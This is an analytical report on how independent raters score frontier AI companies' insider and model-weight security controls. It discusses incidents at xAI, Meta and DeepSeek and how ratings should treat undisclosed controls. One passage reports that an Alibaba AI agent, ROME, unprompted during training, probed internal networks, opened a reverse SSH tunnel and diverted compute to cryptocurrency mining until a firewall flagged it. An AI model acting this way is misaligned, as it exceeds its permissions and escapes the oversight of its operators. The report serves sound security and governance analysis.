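The order changes again for a customer who cares only about protecting weights. On containment measures, SaferAI put Amazon first, followed by Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Wang and colleagues put Microsoft first, Amazon second and Meta last. Stein-Perlman gave 0% to every company in this group that he covered. Meta ranks above Microsoft in two of the three overall rankings that include both, but below it on both security scores where the two differ.

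Meta may have scored low partly because it was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, and so had less reason to describe how it guarded them. Amazon and Microsoft probably swap places because Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before Amazon published the document that SaferAI rated so highly.

The only score in this group for how well any of the three Chinese companies protects its weights is Stein-Perlman's 0% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek published the weights of its main models, and five of the seven companies on the list got the same score, so readers can infer little from it.

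### How independent the raters are

Some of the raters' agreement comes from shared evidence. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's material on safety frameworks, and it relies on Stein-Perlman's tracking of companies' publications to assess their safety research. If SaferAI misreads a framework or Stein-Perlman misses a paper, the mistake can end up in the institute's grading sheets too. That may be how xAI's outdated framework got into the 2026 sheets, though the institute's staff could just as easily have missed the update.

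This overlap explains only part of why the raters agree that Meta ranks above xAI. In summer 2026, Meta scored 0.67 higher than xAI overall on the institute's scale. If the institute rounds its grades down, as it apparently did before, Safety Frameworks can account for at most 0.17 of that difference. Existential Safety, the domain that includes research, can account for at most 0.12, since both companies got an F. The other four domains must therefore account for more than half of the gap.

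The raters also have personal links to one another. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the transparency index and the White House study, and Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the index's first edition. Stein-Perlman was a co-author of the 2023 British review. Shared authors make it more likely that the raters have similar ideas about what counts as evidence, though this doesn't make the scores wrong.

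All the raters depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so one document can change several scores. Amazon's security appendix is the clearest example. Wang and colleagues scored the company before the appendix came out and SaferAI scored it afterwards, but Amazon's controls may not have changed in between.

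## What incidents show about controls the ratings could not see

An incident can reveal a control that a company never described in public, or show that a control failed. The best-documented cases at the seven companies come from xAI. In May 2025, someone at xAI bypassed a review step and changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok. xAI alleges that one of its engineers copied confidential files to his own storage two months later. xAI evidently had more controls than its safety framework mentioned, but by its own account they prevented neither event. No rater had separately scored xAI on the controls that failed.

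### The unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI twice blamed an employee in 2025 for an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. The first change, in February, briefly made Grok censor answers about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI quickly reversed it and attributed it to an unnamed employee.

The second change came at about 3.15 am Pacific time on 14 May and affected the Grok bot that replies to users on X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects, and told users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claims as real. In a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI described the change as an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic, and said it broke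 company policy.

xAI also admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It therefore already had a form of change review, as Amazon does for code. If a rater had asked xAI the day before whether it reviewed changes to Grok's prompt, xAI could honestly have answered yes.

xAI didn't explain how the person got around the review. The rule may have been only a convention, which anyone able to edit the prompt could ignore. In that case xAI needed software that rejects unapproved changes. Or the software may already have done so but let some people override it, for example in an emergency. Then xAI needed fewer people with that power and an alert whenever one of them used it. A rater would have to ask about overrides as well as reviews to tell these cases apart.

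xAI had already had a warning in February. Either it introduced the review after that, and the new control failed within three months, or the review already existed and had probably failed once before. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what happened to the people involved in the May change.

#### What xAI promised, and what it did

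xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised what Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes as "additional checks and measures" to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review.

xAI kept the first promise, at least initially. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) confirms that the prompts went up on GitHub. But by June 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed the last update as December 2025. The institute's list of published prompts includes Grok 3 and Grok 4, while its sheet on current harms treats Grok 4.2 as xAI's current model. It seems unlikely that xAI left its prompts unchanged for those five months.

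Publishing Grok's prompt on GitHub is also a limited control on staff, because an employee could change the live prompt without changing the public copy, and readers would not notice. In its Summer 2025 edition, the institute listed verification that companies use their published prompts as part of best practice, but it recorded no such verification for xAI.

The second promise matters more for insider control, but there is no public evidence that xAI kept it. Its June 2026 framework has no two-person rule, and no outside auditor has publicly confirmed that the new checks exist. The institute's 2026 sheets mention no third unauthorised change, which is mildly encouraging, though a subtler edit than the one in May might never have become known.

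#### How the ratings treated the changes

SaferAI had no criterion for who could edit a live prompt, although later events seem to support its low opinion of xAI in October 2024. It based its July 2025 edition only on frameworks, so the May incident could not affect xAI's score.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 scorecard was its first after both changes. Staff recorded the changes under prompt transparency and misdated the February one to 2024. Reviewers credited xAI, alongside Anthropic, for publishing its prompts. Publishing them and answering the survey helped xAI earn a C+ for Information Sharing, its highest grade in any domain.

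In its published comments on governance in that edition, the panel discusses xAI's legal status and Musk's support for a California AI bill but does not mention the prompt changes. The incidents would have fit more naturally in the governance domain, where the institute assessed whether day-to-day operations put accountability first.

### The engineer who left for OpenAI

On 28 August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly taking trade secrets. The details come from xAI's *Complaint* (2025) and remain allegations. Li did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI sues engineer for allegedly taking secrets to OpenAI* (2025).

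Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. xAI describes his access as "restricted and controlled", but also says he had access to components across its entire technology stack. Both may be true of a small company where a few people build everything. Least privilege offers little protection there, because the job requires broad access.

xAI gives the following sequence of events:

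- 25 July 2025: Li copied files from his company laptop to personal storage. He renamed and compressed them first, and deleted his browser history and system logs.
- 28 July: he resigned, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.
- 1 August: on his last day, he signed a certificate that he had returned all company material.
- 11 August: xAI discovered the copying in a routine review of logs from its security software.

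The software was supposed to "detect and prevent" the removal of data, but it evidently recorded the transfer without blocking it, and xAI did not notice for 17 days. The records survived Li's alleged attempt to delete his traces, presumably because the software kept them somewhere he couldn't reach. When he left, xAI relied on his signature and did not investigate further. If xAI's account is right, checking the same logs when he resigned would have uncovered the copying while he still worked there.

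xAI says that Li admitted the theft in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. It describes the stolen material as "cutting-edge AI technologies" and, in its account of the copying, does not specify model weights. A large model's weights would also be much harder to move through a laptop than code or documents. The case is therefore better evidence about xAI's control over engineers' files than about its protection of weights.

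#### What xAI disclosed in court

The complaint lists more security measures than xAI's framework did at the time, including background checks, an information security team, encrypted laptops, and data-handling training that ends with a test. xAI also reports using NIST 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information, as its baseline, and complying with SOC 2 Type II, in which an outside auditor examines whether controls worked over a period of time.

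xAI had updated its framework on 20 August, eight days before it filed the complaint, and SaferAI gave that version 0% on containment measures. Anyone who took the score to mean that xAI had no security measures was almost certainly wrong.

xAI had a legal reason to be more forthcoming in court. Under the federal law it was suing under, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. This gave xAI an incentive to make its security look good, so readers should treat the list with some caution. It is still more specific than anything the raters had to work with.

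However, more disclosure might not have made the insider control score more accurate. Laptop encryption protects files if a laptop is stolen, and background checks may screen out some risky applicants, but neither does much about a trusted engineer with legitimate access to the files. A rater with xAI's full list might have given the company a respectable security score and still missed the two gaps that mattered here: software that didn't block the transfer and a departure process that relied on a signature.

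#### What the courts have decided

xAI also sued OpenAI. In Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025), it accuses its rival of hiring at least eight employees to gain access to proprietary information, and of targeting Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, for their access to code. A federal judge dismissed that suit in February 2026. She later dismissed the amended version too, without letting xAI revise it again, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. The judge found that xAI had not shown misconduct by OpenAI. Her rulings don't settle whether Li copied the files, which is the subject of the separate case against him.

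The Future of Life Institute mentions neither suit in its 2026 xAI entries on major safety incidents and whistleblower treatment. xAI's governance grade fell from D to F in that edition, but nothing connects the fall to Li.

### Dismissals for leaks at Meta

Meta has publicly acted against staff who leak information. In a January 2025 memo that was later leaked, its chief information security officer, Guy Rosen, warned employees that Meta would punish leaks, including by dismissal. Meta then dismissed about 20 people for leaking details of internal meetings and said more dismissals might follow, according to the Future of Life Institute.

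Meta apparently traced these insiders, which suggests it has some ability to monitor what employees do with confidential information, although meeting notes are very different from model weights. The institute recorded the dismissals in its indicator on whistleblowing culture, where they can only lower Meta's grade. That is reasonable for the indicator, since monitoring that catches a thief can also catch an employee trying to warn the public. But the Index has no indicator under which Meta could get credit for detecting leaks.

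### An open database at DeepSeek and an agent at Alibaba

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million records, including users' chats in plain text, system logs and tokens for accessing DeepSeek's services. The Future of Life Institute reports that an intruder might have been able to move from there into other DeepSeek systems.

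Wiz couldn't find a security contact, so its researchers emailed many addresses and guessed at employees' LinkedIn profiles. DeepSeek secured the database within about half an hour but never replied. The database was exposed to outsiders, and the institute does not report that any employee misused the data. The exposure suggests that DeepSeek lacked some very basic checks at the time, but it involved user data and internal systems, and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models anyway.

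The institute first rated DeepSeek in Summer 2025, after Wiz had found the database, so there was no earlier grade to test. It had no indicator for incidents until Summer 2026. In the same 2026 entry, staff dated a cyberattack on DeepSeek to January 2026, but the Reuters report they link to is from January 2025.

Forbes reported in March 2026 that an experimental AI agent at Alibaba, called ROME, had begun probing the company's internal networks during training without any instruction to do so. It opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a network that lets an outside machine reach back in, and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. No employee or outside attacker was involved. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity, which the research team had not noticed.

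The agent already had legitimate access to the machines it ran on, much like an insider. Monitoring outgoing traffic is also one of the better ways to catch an employee copying weights, and here it at least raised an alarm. No rater had recorded this control at Alibaba.

The institute's entry on the ROME incident appears to contain a mistake in Alibaba's favour. It lists five incident-response measures and attributes them to the company survey, which Alibaba didn't answer. They match the five that Z.ai ticked, so staff probably put them in the wrong company's row. A reviewer could easily have credited Alibaba with emergency drills and a round-the-clock duty roster it had never claimed to have.

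Z.ai's entry covers a finding by a Chinese government cybersecurity centre that the company's Qingyan chatbot had collected more information than users authorised. The finding concerned Z.ai's data practices, so it is not evidence about insiders or outside attackers.

### Whether grades moved afterwards

The table compares the 2026 grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) in the domain where the institute recorded each incident.

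| Company | Incident | Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt | Information Sharing | C | D |
| DeepSeek | Open database | Current Harms | D+ | D- |
| Alibaba | Agent that mined cryptocurrency | Current Harms | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | Excessive data collection | Current Harms | D | C- |

Alibaba and Z.ai rose in the same edition that introduced the indicator for incidents. The domain also counts models' results on safety benchmarks, and the institute called Alibaba's "stronger-than-expected". It also praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The praise may partly refer to the paper that reported the ROME incident. DeepSeek's fall coincided with the new indicator, but the institute also began to assess military use in the same domain. The prompt changes at xAI are unlikely to explain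 its drop in 2026, because the institute had already recorded them a year earlier.

### Why so few cases become public

Companies that attract more attention from journalists or publish more about their own failures will tend to have longer incident records than other companies with the same problems. Grok answers people in public on X, so users noticed the May change almost at once. A similar change to a tool that only employees use might have gone unreported. The Li case is public because xAI sued, and the ROME case because researchers wrote about it.

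A clean record is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose one company has ten cases of improper access in a year and detects one, while another has a single case and detects it. If neither publishes anything, both appear to have had no incidents, although the first has much weaker controls. Better monitoring can make a company look worse, because it finds more incidents to disclose.

None of the cases above involves Microsoft or Amazon, but that is very weak evidence about their security, because the Future of Life Institute collects incident reports company by company and doesn't rate either of them.

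Companies share some information about incidents privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Meta, have agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities and on unauthorised access to frontier models. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had exchanged such information, but the Future of Life Institute notes that it did not say which companies or what kinds of incidents were involved.

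New reporting laws may not reveal much more about insiders. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the authorities within 15 days, and New York's law will require it within 72 hours. But according to the institute's summary of both laws, unauthorised access to weights or theft of them counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an employee could sell a model's weights to a competitor without meeting that part of the definition.

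## How raters score silence, and what silence can show

Most raters give a company no credit for a control it does not mention, and readers can easily take the low score to mean that the control is missing. Stelling et al. and Wang et al. score an unmentioned item as zero. The Future of Life Institute leaves the decision to its reviewers, and AI Lab Watch (2025) states no rule. The scoring rule matters a great deal for insider controls because companies publish so little about them. Silence can suggest that a company's controls are weak, but how strongly depends on what the company would lose by disclosing them and whether anyone would reward it for doing so.

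### What each rater does with a gap

| Rater | An item the company does not mention | Does silence count as absence? |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 0% | Yes, within a published framework. A company with no framework gets no score. |
| Future of Life Institute | Each reviewer decides. Staff give 0 for missing details of a whistleblowing policy. | Often, but there is no general rule. |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 | In the score, yes. By their definition, a 0 means only that they found too little evidence. |
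| Wan and colleagues | 0 | No, because their index scores disclosure and not practice. |
| AI Lab Watch | No stated rule. The scores rest on public information. | Apparently, yes. |

SaferAI is more lenient towards companies that publish no framework, because it doesn't score them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are unscored for this reason. Cohere, a Canadian developer, published a framework and came last of the twelve companies scored, with 8%. A company that expects a low score can therefore avoid one by not publishing a framework.

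The Future of Life Institute writes that, for the companies near the bottom of the governance domain, the assessment "turned largely on absence of evidence", and its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret that absence. A missing policy can count against a company, while a lack of scandals can count in its favor.

The institute's recommendations are also inconsistent. It advises xAI to build a substantial safety team because there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", which treats silence as a sign that no such team exists. For Google DeepMind, the institute writes that it "remains unclear" which internal body can stop a deployment. That wording is more accurate and would have suited xAI too, since xAI had not answered the survey where it could have described its team.

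The institute tends to leave out subjects on which nearly every company is silent. For example, it has no indicator for what companies invest in protecting model weights. If the whole industry stays silent, companies can therefore avoid a grade that a single silent company would have received.

The institute also lets reviewers decide how much weight to give its briefing on Chinese regulation. It says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own voluntary promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and government standards, which are common in China.

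Wang and colleagues define a zero most carefully, as meaning that their search did not find enough documentation, either because the documents fell short or because there were none. They also acknowledge that the commitment on weight security seems inappropriate for signatories that largely do not develop models, so some of the eleven zeros on that commitment may belong to companies with few weights to protect.

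The transparency index labels its gaps more clearly. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* prints "Not disclosed" next to the score for items such as the name of xAI's web crawler and how websites can opt out of it. Some items in the index must exist even if a company doesn't disclose them, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model.

### One company under four rules

Suppose a rater has ten criteria of equal weight. A company says enough about four of them to earn 70%, 50%, 50% and 30%, and says nothing about the other six. The four scores add up to 200, and the company's overall score depends on how the rater treats the other six criteria.

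| Rule for the six gaps | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Score them as zero | 200 / 10 | 20% |
| Leave them out | 200 / 4 | 50% |
| Fill them with a peer average of 30% | (200 + 6 × 30) / 10 | 38% |
| Publish the possible range | 200 / 10 to (200 + 6 × 100) / 10 | 20% to 80% |

Scoring gaps as zero rewards a company for writing something about every control. If the company discloses a fifth control that earns only 10%, its total rises from 20% to 21%. The rule's main advantage is that disclosing never lowers a company's score, but a company can also raise its score by adding a sentence that commits it to almost nothing.

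Leaving gaps out of the score rewards selective disclosure. The company could raise its score from 50% to 57% by deleting the passage that earned 30%, and to 70% by deleting everything except its best passage. A rater that used this rule for insider controls would give companies a reason to describe only their strongest control.

When a rater fills gaps with a peer average, companies that are worse than their peers score higher by not disclosing. If such a company disclosed a control that scores 10%, its total would fall from 38% to 36%, because the rater had assumed 30%. If the better companies are also the ones that disclose, the peer average will be too high for those that don't.

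A rater who publishes a range doesn't have to guess about undisclosed controls. Disclosing a fifth control worth 30% would narrow the range to between 23% and 73%, raising the company's minimum and lowering its maximum. Whether this rewards disclosure depends on whether the reader looks at the minimum or the maximum. A cautious customer will look at the minimum, which is the same as the score under the zero rule.

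SaferAI's scores show that the choice can change real rankings. The table uses the seven governance criteria compared earlier, from named risk owners to protection for staff who speak up. It weights them equally, which SaferAI does not, and treats each 0% as silence.

| Company | Criteria with some credit | Gaps as zero | Gaps left out | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7 of 7 | 46% | 46% | 46% |
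| Amazon | 4 of 7 | 29% | 50% | 29% to 71% |
| xAI | 5 of 7 | 19% | 26% | 19% to 47% |
| Meta | 4 of 7 | 17% | 30% | 17% to 60% |

Microsoft is well ahead of Amazon if gaps count as zero, and slightly behind if they are left out. The order of Meta and xAI also reverses. Counting gaps as zero is probably too harsh on companies as large as Amazon and Meta. But leaving them out is too generous, because it assumes that whatever Amazon didn't write about is as good as what it did write about.

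### What sustainability ratings suggest

Investors have had the same problem for years with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. *Four Things No One Will Tell You About ESG Data* (Kotsantonis and Serafeim, 2019) points out that rating firms use different methods to fill large gaps in company data. An investor who compares two ratings may therefore be comparing the firms' guesses about missing data.

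*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their scores. It attributed 56% of the divergence to raters measuring the same thing differently, 38% to raters covering different things, and 6% to raters weighting those things differently. AI raters seem to have a similar problem. Different weights could not explain why SaferAI put Meta above Google DeepMind while AI Lab Watch put Meta far below.

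More disclosure might not reduce disagreement among the raters. *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that ESG raters generally disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. One likely reason is that raters make similar assumptions when they have no information, but can interpret detailed information differently. AI Lab Watch may have given five of seven companies the same 0% for security because it made the same assumption about each company's missing information. If all seven companies described their insider controls, raters would probably start to disagree about details, such as whether a two-person rule with an emergency exception deserves full credit.

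### Why silence can be bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that silence reveals poor quality. Suppose companies know the quality of their own security, customers do not, and any company can prove its quality at no cost. The best company will do so, because customers would otherwise take it for average. Customers then know that every silent company is worse than the best one, so the next best has a reason to prove its quality too. This continues until only the worst company has no reason to disclose, and customers can infer its quality from its silence.

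*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* credits the result, known as unravelling, to separate papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", assuming that the hidden facts are very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is then to disclose everything.

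In giving a zero for silence, SaferAI acts like this sceptical buyer. But the argument holds only if disclosure has no downside for the company, and describing its security may help an attacker, reveal something to competitors or create a legal obligation.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs a company the equivalent of *c* points of quality. Customers value each silent company at the average quality of all silent companies, which is *t*/2 if every company below some threshold *t* stays silent. A company at the threshold gets *t* − *c* by disclosing and *t*/2 by staying silent. It must be indifferent between the two, so the threshold is twice the disclosure cost (*t* = 2*c*).

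| Cost of disclosure | Companies that stay silent | Their average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, except possibly the very worst | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 25 | Those below 50 | 25 |
| 40 | Those below 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

At a cost of 10, a customer who hears nothing can be fairly confident that the company is weak. At a cost of 40, some silent companies have a quality of 79, and silent companies average only 10 points below the average for all companies. A score of zero is too low for a typical silent company by 10 points in the first case and 40 in the second.

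The benefit of disclosure matters as much as the cost. If customers care only a quarter as much about quality, a cost of 10 keeps as many companies silent as a cost of 40 did before. Insider controls are probably a similar case. A company with excellent controls on its staff would gain almost nothing in the ratings by describing them, so even a small risk could keep it quiet.

Customers also have to notice when a company leaves something out. A published list of criteria helps them see what is missing. No major scorecard includes a criterion on whether a second person must approve the export of model weights, so few customers will notice that a company hasn't mentioned it.

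Milgrom's salesman also has to tell the truth, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. An outsider can't ask an AI developer to demonstrate a two-person rule. California's fines for breaking a published framework give some protection, but only once somebody discovers the violation. If companies can exaggerate without much risk, a rater learns less from one company's claims and from another's silence.

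In Milgrom's model, the salesman can be as vague as he likes as long as he tells the truth. A fully sceptical reader would take a vague phrase to mean the least that would make it true. On that reading, Microsoft's "robust baseline security protection" for its lower-risk models commits the company to hardly more than silence would. SaferAI is usually a little more generous, giving 10% for a bare acknowledgement.

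A company may also stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience prefers, a reason that *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) adds to the economists' reasons for non-disclosure. Meta's dismissals for leaking, for example, might reassure a customer who worries about stolen weights but alarm one who worries about how whistleblowers are treated. A company that expects both reactions might reasonably keep such a fact to itself.

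Silence is sometimes a good sign. *No news is good news* models a firm that risks a lawsuit if it hides bad news. That risk gives the firm a reason to announce problems early, so investors treat silence as mildly favourable, and the firm then has less reason to publish good news. The same reasoning could apply to security incidents if the law required companies to report them. It doesn't yet apply to most thefts of model weights, because the reporting rules in California and New York seem to cover them only if someone is hurt.

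### How readers react to silence

Ordinary readers are less sceptical than Milgrom's buyer. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. One player knew a secret number and could either show it to a second player or say nothing. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess. The first player earned more for a high guess, accurate or not.

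Players with favourable numbers showed them and players with unfavourable numbers tended to hide them, much as the theory predicts. But without repeated feedback, many of the guessers were not suspicious enough of hidden numbers. The players who hid their numbers expected this, and their expectations were accurate on average, so they gained by hiding low numbers.

Customers of AI companies get even less feedback than these guessers did. Those who assume that a silent company has decent insider controls may never find out they were wrong, since most improper access stays private. According to a VoxEU column on the experiment, policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". Ratings could do this, and a harsh score for non-disclosure would at least counter readers' tendency to be too trusting. But the secret number in the game cost nothing to reveal, so the experiment does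 not show how suspicious to be when a company has a good reason for secrecy.

### What came out when companies spoke

The transparency index offers some direct evidence of how much information companies have but don't publish. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves, and the average score was 37 out of 100. For the second, in May 2024, they asked companies to write reports, and the average rose to 58. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the rise. New information accounted for roughly half of the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

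Companies are unlikely to have changed 16 or 17 practices in seven months, so much of what they disclosed must already have been true when the first edition gave them no points for it. Some disclosures were that a company did *not* do something. Several companies, for instance, explained that they used no human labour to create training data. The 2023 scores therefore couldn't show whether a company that stayed silent about a practice had it or not. A zero on security can likewise miss measures a company has, such as those xAI listed in its lawsuit but not in its framework.

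xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded those thresholds. In August, xAI published the final framework without the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues mention this sequence in a footnote. It doesn't prove why xAI removed the thresholds, but it gives readers much better grounds for suspicion than they would have with a company that never published any.

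Some withdrawals look less serious. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and still scored 66 out of 100, well above the average. Raters could learn more from such changes if they recorded separately when a company stops disclosing something. SaferAI already compares successive frameworks, but its scores don't distinguish a deleted commitment from one that never existed.

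### The case for scoring silence as zero

The best argument for a zero is that outsiders can't rely on a control they have never heard of. A company could drop an unannounced two-person rule to save time before a product launch, and no customer or regulator would know. California couldn't fine the company either, because it never promised to keep the rule. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to legal liability, but argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this accountability.

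The rule also gives companies a reason to publish. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly where their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. A rater that ignored gaps would remove that pressure and, as the worked example shows, might encourage companies to delete information they had already published.

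The pressure appears to have limits, though. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues scored, all ranked in the middle of the 2025 index. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. They also don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest. Low scores may push a company to publish as much as its rivals do, but that would achieve little on insider controls while those rivals publish almost nothing about them.

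### Secrecy, regulators and good writing

The most obvious objection is that secrecy can protect security. Wang and colleagues concede that security concerns may explain why companies publish little about their weight protection and insider-threat detection. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised the White House that they would publish how they met their commitments. Some may also lack authority to disclose information they share with governments or other companies.

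The strength of the objection depends on the detail. A company shouldn't publish which actions trigger an alarm, who can approve an emergency exception or how large a transfer has to be before the software blocks it, because a thief could use all of these. It is much harder to see how a thief could use the fact that exporting weights requires two people, except to conclude that bribing one won't be enough.

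Public secrecy is also a weaker defence against insiders than against outsiders. An engineer who works with model weights already knows which approvals the work needs, because getting them is part of the job. Keeping the approval rules off the company's website hides them from customers and from criminals looking for someone to bribe, but not from the engineer. The exception is monitoring that a company conceals from its own staff, because publicity could do real damage there.

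By the calculation above, a developer loses little by confirming that a control exists and a lot by describing its design. A rater could therefore reasonably treat silence about whether a control exists as a warning sign, and silence about its design as almost uninformative. SaferAI mostly asks for detail in its criteria, so its zeros and low scores don't separate the two kinds of silence.

If a rater lists four controls and a company confirms three, everyone can see which one it didn't confirm. A company with only three of the four may therefore prefer to say nothing about any of them, even though it is better protected than most. Its silence would look the same as that of a company with no controls.

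Another objection is that Chinese companies may report to regulators what American companies put in public frameworks. This is true of some subjects. The Future of Life Institute lists the main duties under China's national AI rules as algorithm filings, security assessments before release, labelling of AI-generated content, records of training data sources, and rules on what a model must refuse. None of these obviously concerns which employees can copy model weights. The objection therefore seems weaker for insider controls than for content or data, though Chinese companies may have told regulators more than the rules require. The same objection applies to Western companies that file confidential documents with the EU's AI Office.

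A third problem is that a company with a well-written framework may outscore one with better practices. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write, came third of twelve with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind with 20%. G42's framework may be better, but a company that knows what a rater looks for can write its framework to match, and the rater can't tell whether the company's practices changed as a result. Under the zero rule, a well-protected company with a short framework loses points for each omission and falls behind companies with longer frameworks and weaker protections.

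### Ways to show a control without giving it away

Amazon's appendix is the best evidence against the claim that companies can't discuss these matters in public. Stelling and colleagues argue more generally that a specific commitment by one company weakens the claim that such commitments are impractical for the others.

Amazon does have more to gain than most from disclosing its security controls, because it sells cloud services to businesses that ask about security before they buy. Wan and colleagues found that companies focused on business customers were considerably more transparent than those focused on consumers, and the top three companies in their index were all business-focused. A consumer company such as Meta may have equally good controls but fewer customers who would ask about them. Silence would therefore be more worrying at Microsoft, which also has a large cloud business, than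 at Meta.

Companies that don't want to publish three pages could confirm that a control exists without describing its design. They could say in one sentence that no employee, including senior executives, can export the weights of an unreleased model without a second person's approval. That statement is specific enough for a regulator to enforce and for an employee to recognise if it were false. It would not show that the control works, as the failure of xAI's prompt review illustrates.

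A certificate, such as the SOC 2 Type II compliance that xAI claimed in court, adds an outside check, but readers need to know what the audit covered. A company could have its public service audited and leave out the machines where it trains new models, which hold the unreleased weights. Certification also doesn't rule out gaps that an insider can exploit, judging by the copying that xAI alleged in the same complaint.

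Confidential audits could go further. An auditor could inspect access lists, try to export weights with only one approval and read the logs, then publish a short verdict on each control without describing how the control works. Stelling and colleagues let strong outside verification make up for missing public detail on some criteria, but they warn that a company might choose auditors who lack the expertise or independence to be useful. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may help if they test staff access.

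### Scores that keep the unknown visible

Raters could also show what they don't know by publishing separate scores for disclosure and practice. In the worked example, the company disclosed 40% of the criteria and averaged 50% on those it disclosed. Multiplying the two gives its 20% score under the zero rule. Another company could disclose everything, average 20% and get the same total. The second company is known to be weak, but the first might be fairly strong, so a customer would want to treat them differently.

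A separate score for practice would need evidence of what developers actually do. SaferAI has only the frameworks, so it would still be scoring a text. The Future of Life Institute could do better in domains where it has test results, incidents or court records, but it has little such evidence on insider controls. Separate scores would at least make the lack of evidence obvious.

An "unknown" mark is simpler, and would suit insider controls best. For each control, a rater could record one of four findings:

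- An outsider has confirmed it.
- The company says it has it.
- The company says it does not have it.
- The company has said nothing.

The third finding deserves a separate mark because raters currently give so little credit for candour. Z.ai, for instance, admitted that it had commissioned no outside testing, and its grade was no better than those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which said nothing on the subject. A separate mark would at least show readers which of the three had answered the question.

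Published ranges are the most exact of the three designs and the hardest to use. A range of 20% to 80% reflects the rater's uncertainty, but it overlaps with nearly every other company's range, so it rarely shows which of two companies is better. A rater could narrow it by assuming that no company does better in private than the best published practice. SaferAI already calculates such a ceiling, at 54% overall. The assumption might be wrong for security, because the companies with the strongest controls may also be the most secretive.

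Raters have some reason to resist all of this. In the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch defended his percentages, saying that they convey a lot of real information and that more conservative alternatives would not. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help readers find the interesting parts without having to read a huge amount of prose. A table that listed most insider controls as "unknown" would be accurate, but few people would pay it much attention, and companies would feel little pressure to fill it in.

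A time limit could restore some of that pressure. The rater would mark a control as unknown, ask the company about it, and change the mark to zero if the company had neither answered nor offered confidential evidence by the next edition. A zero would mean that the company had declined to answer a specific question it could have answered safely. The Future of Life Institute already sends a survey for each edition, so it would only need to add the questions and publish the rule in advance.
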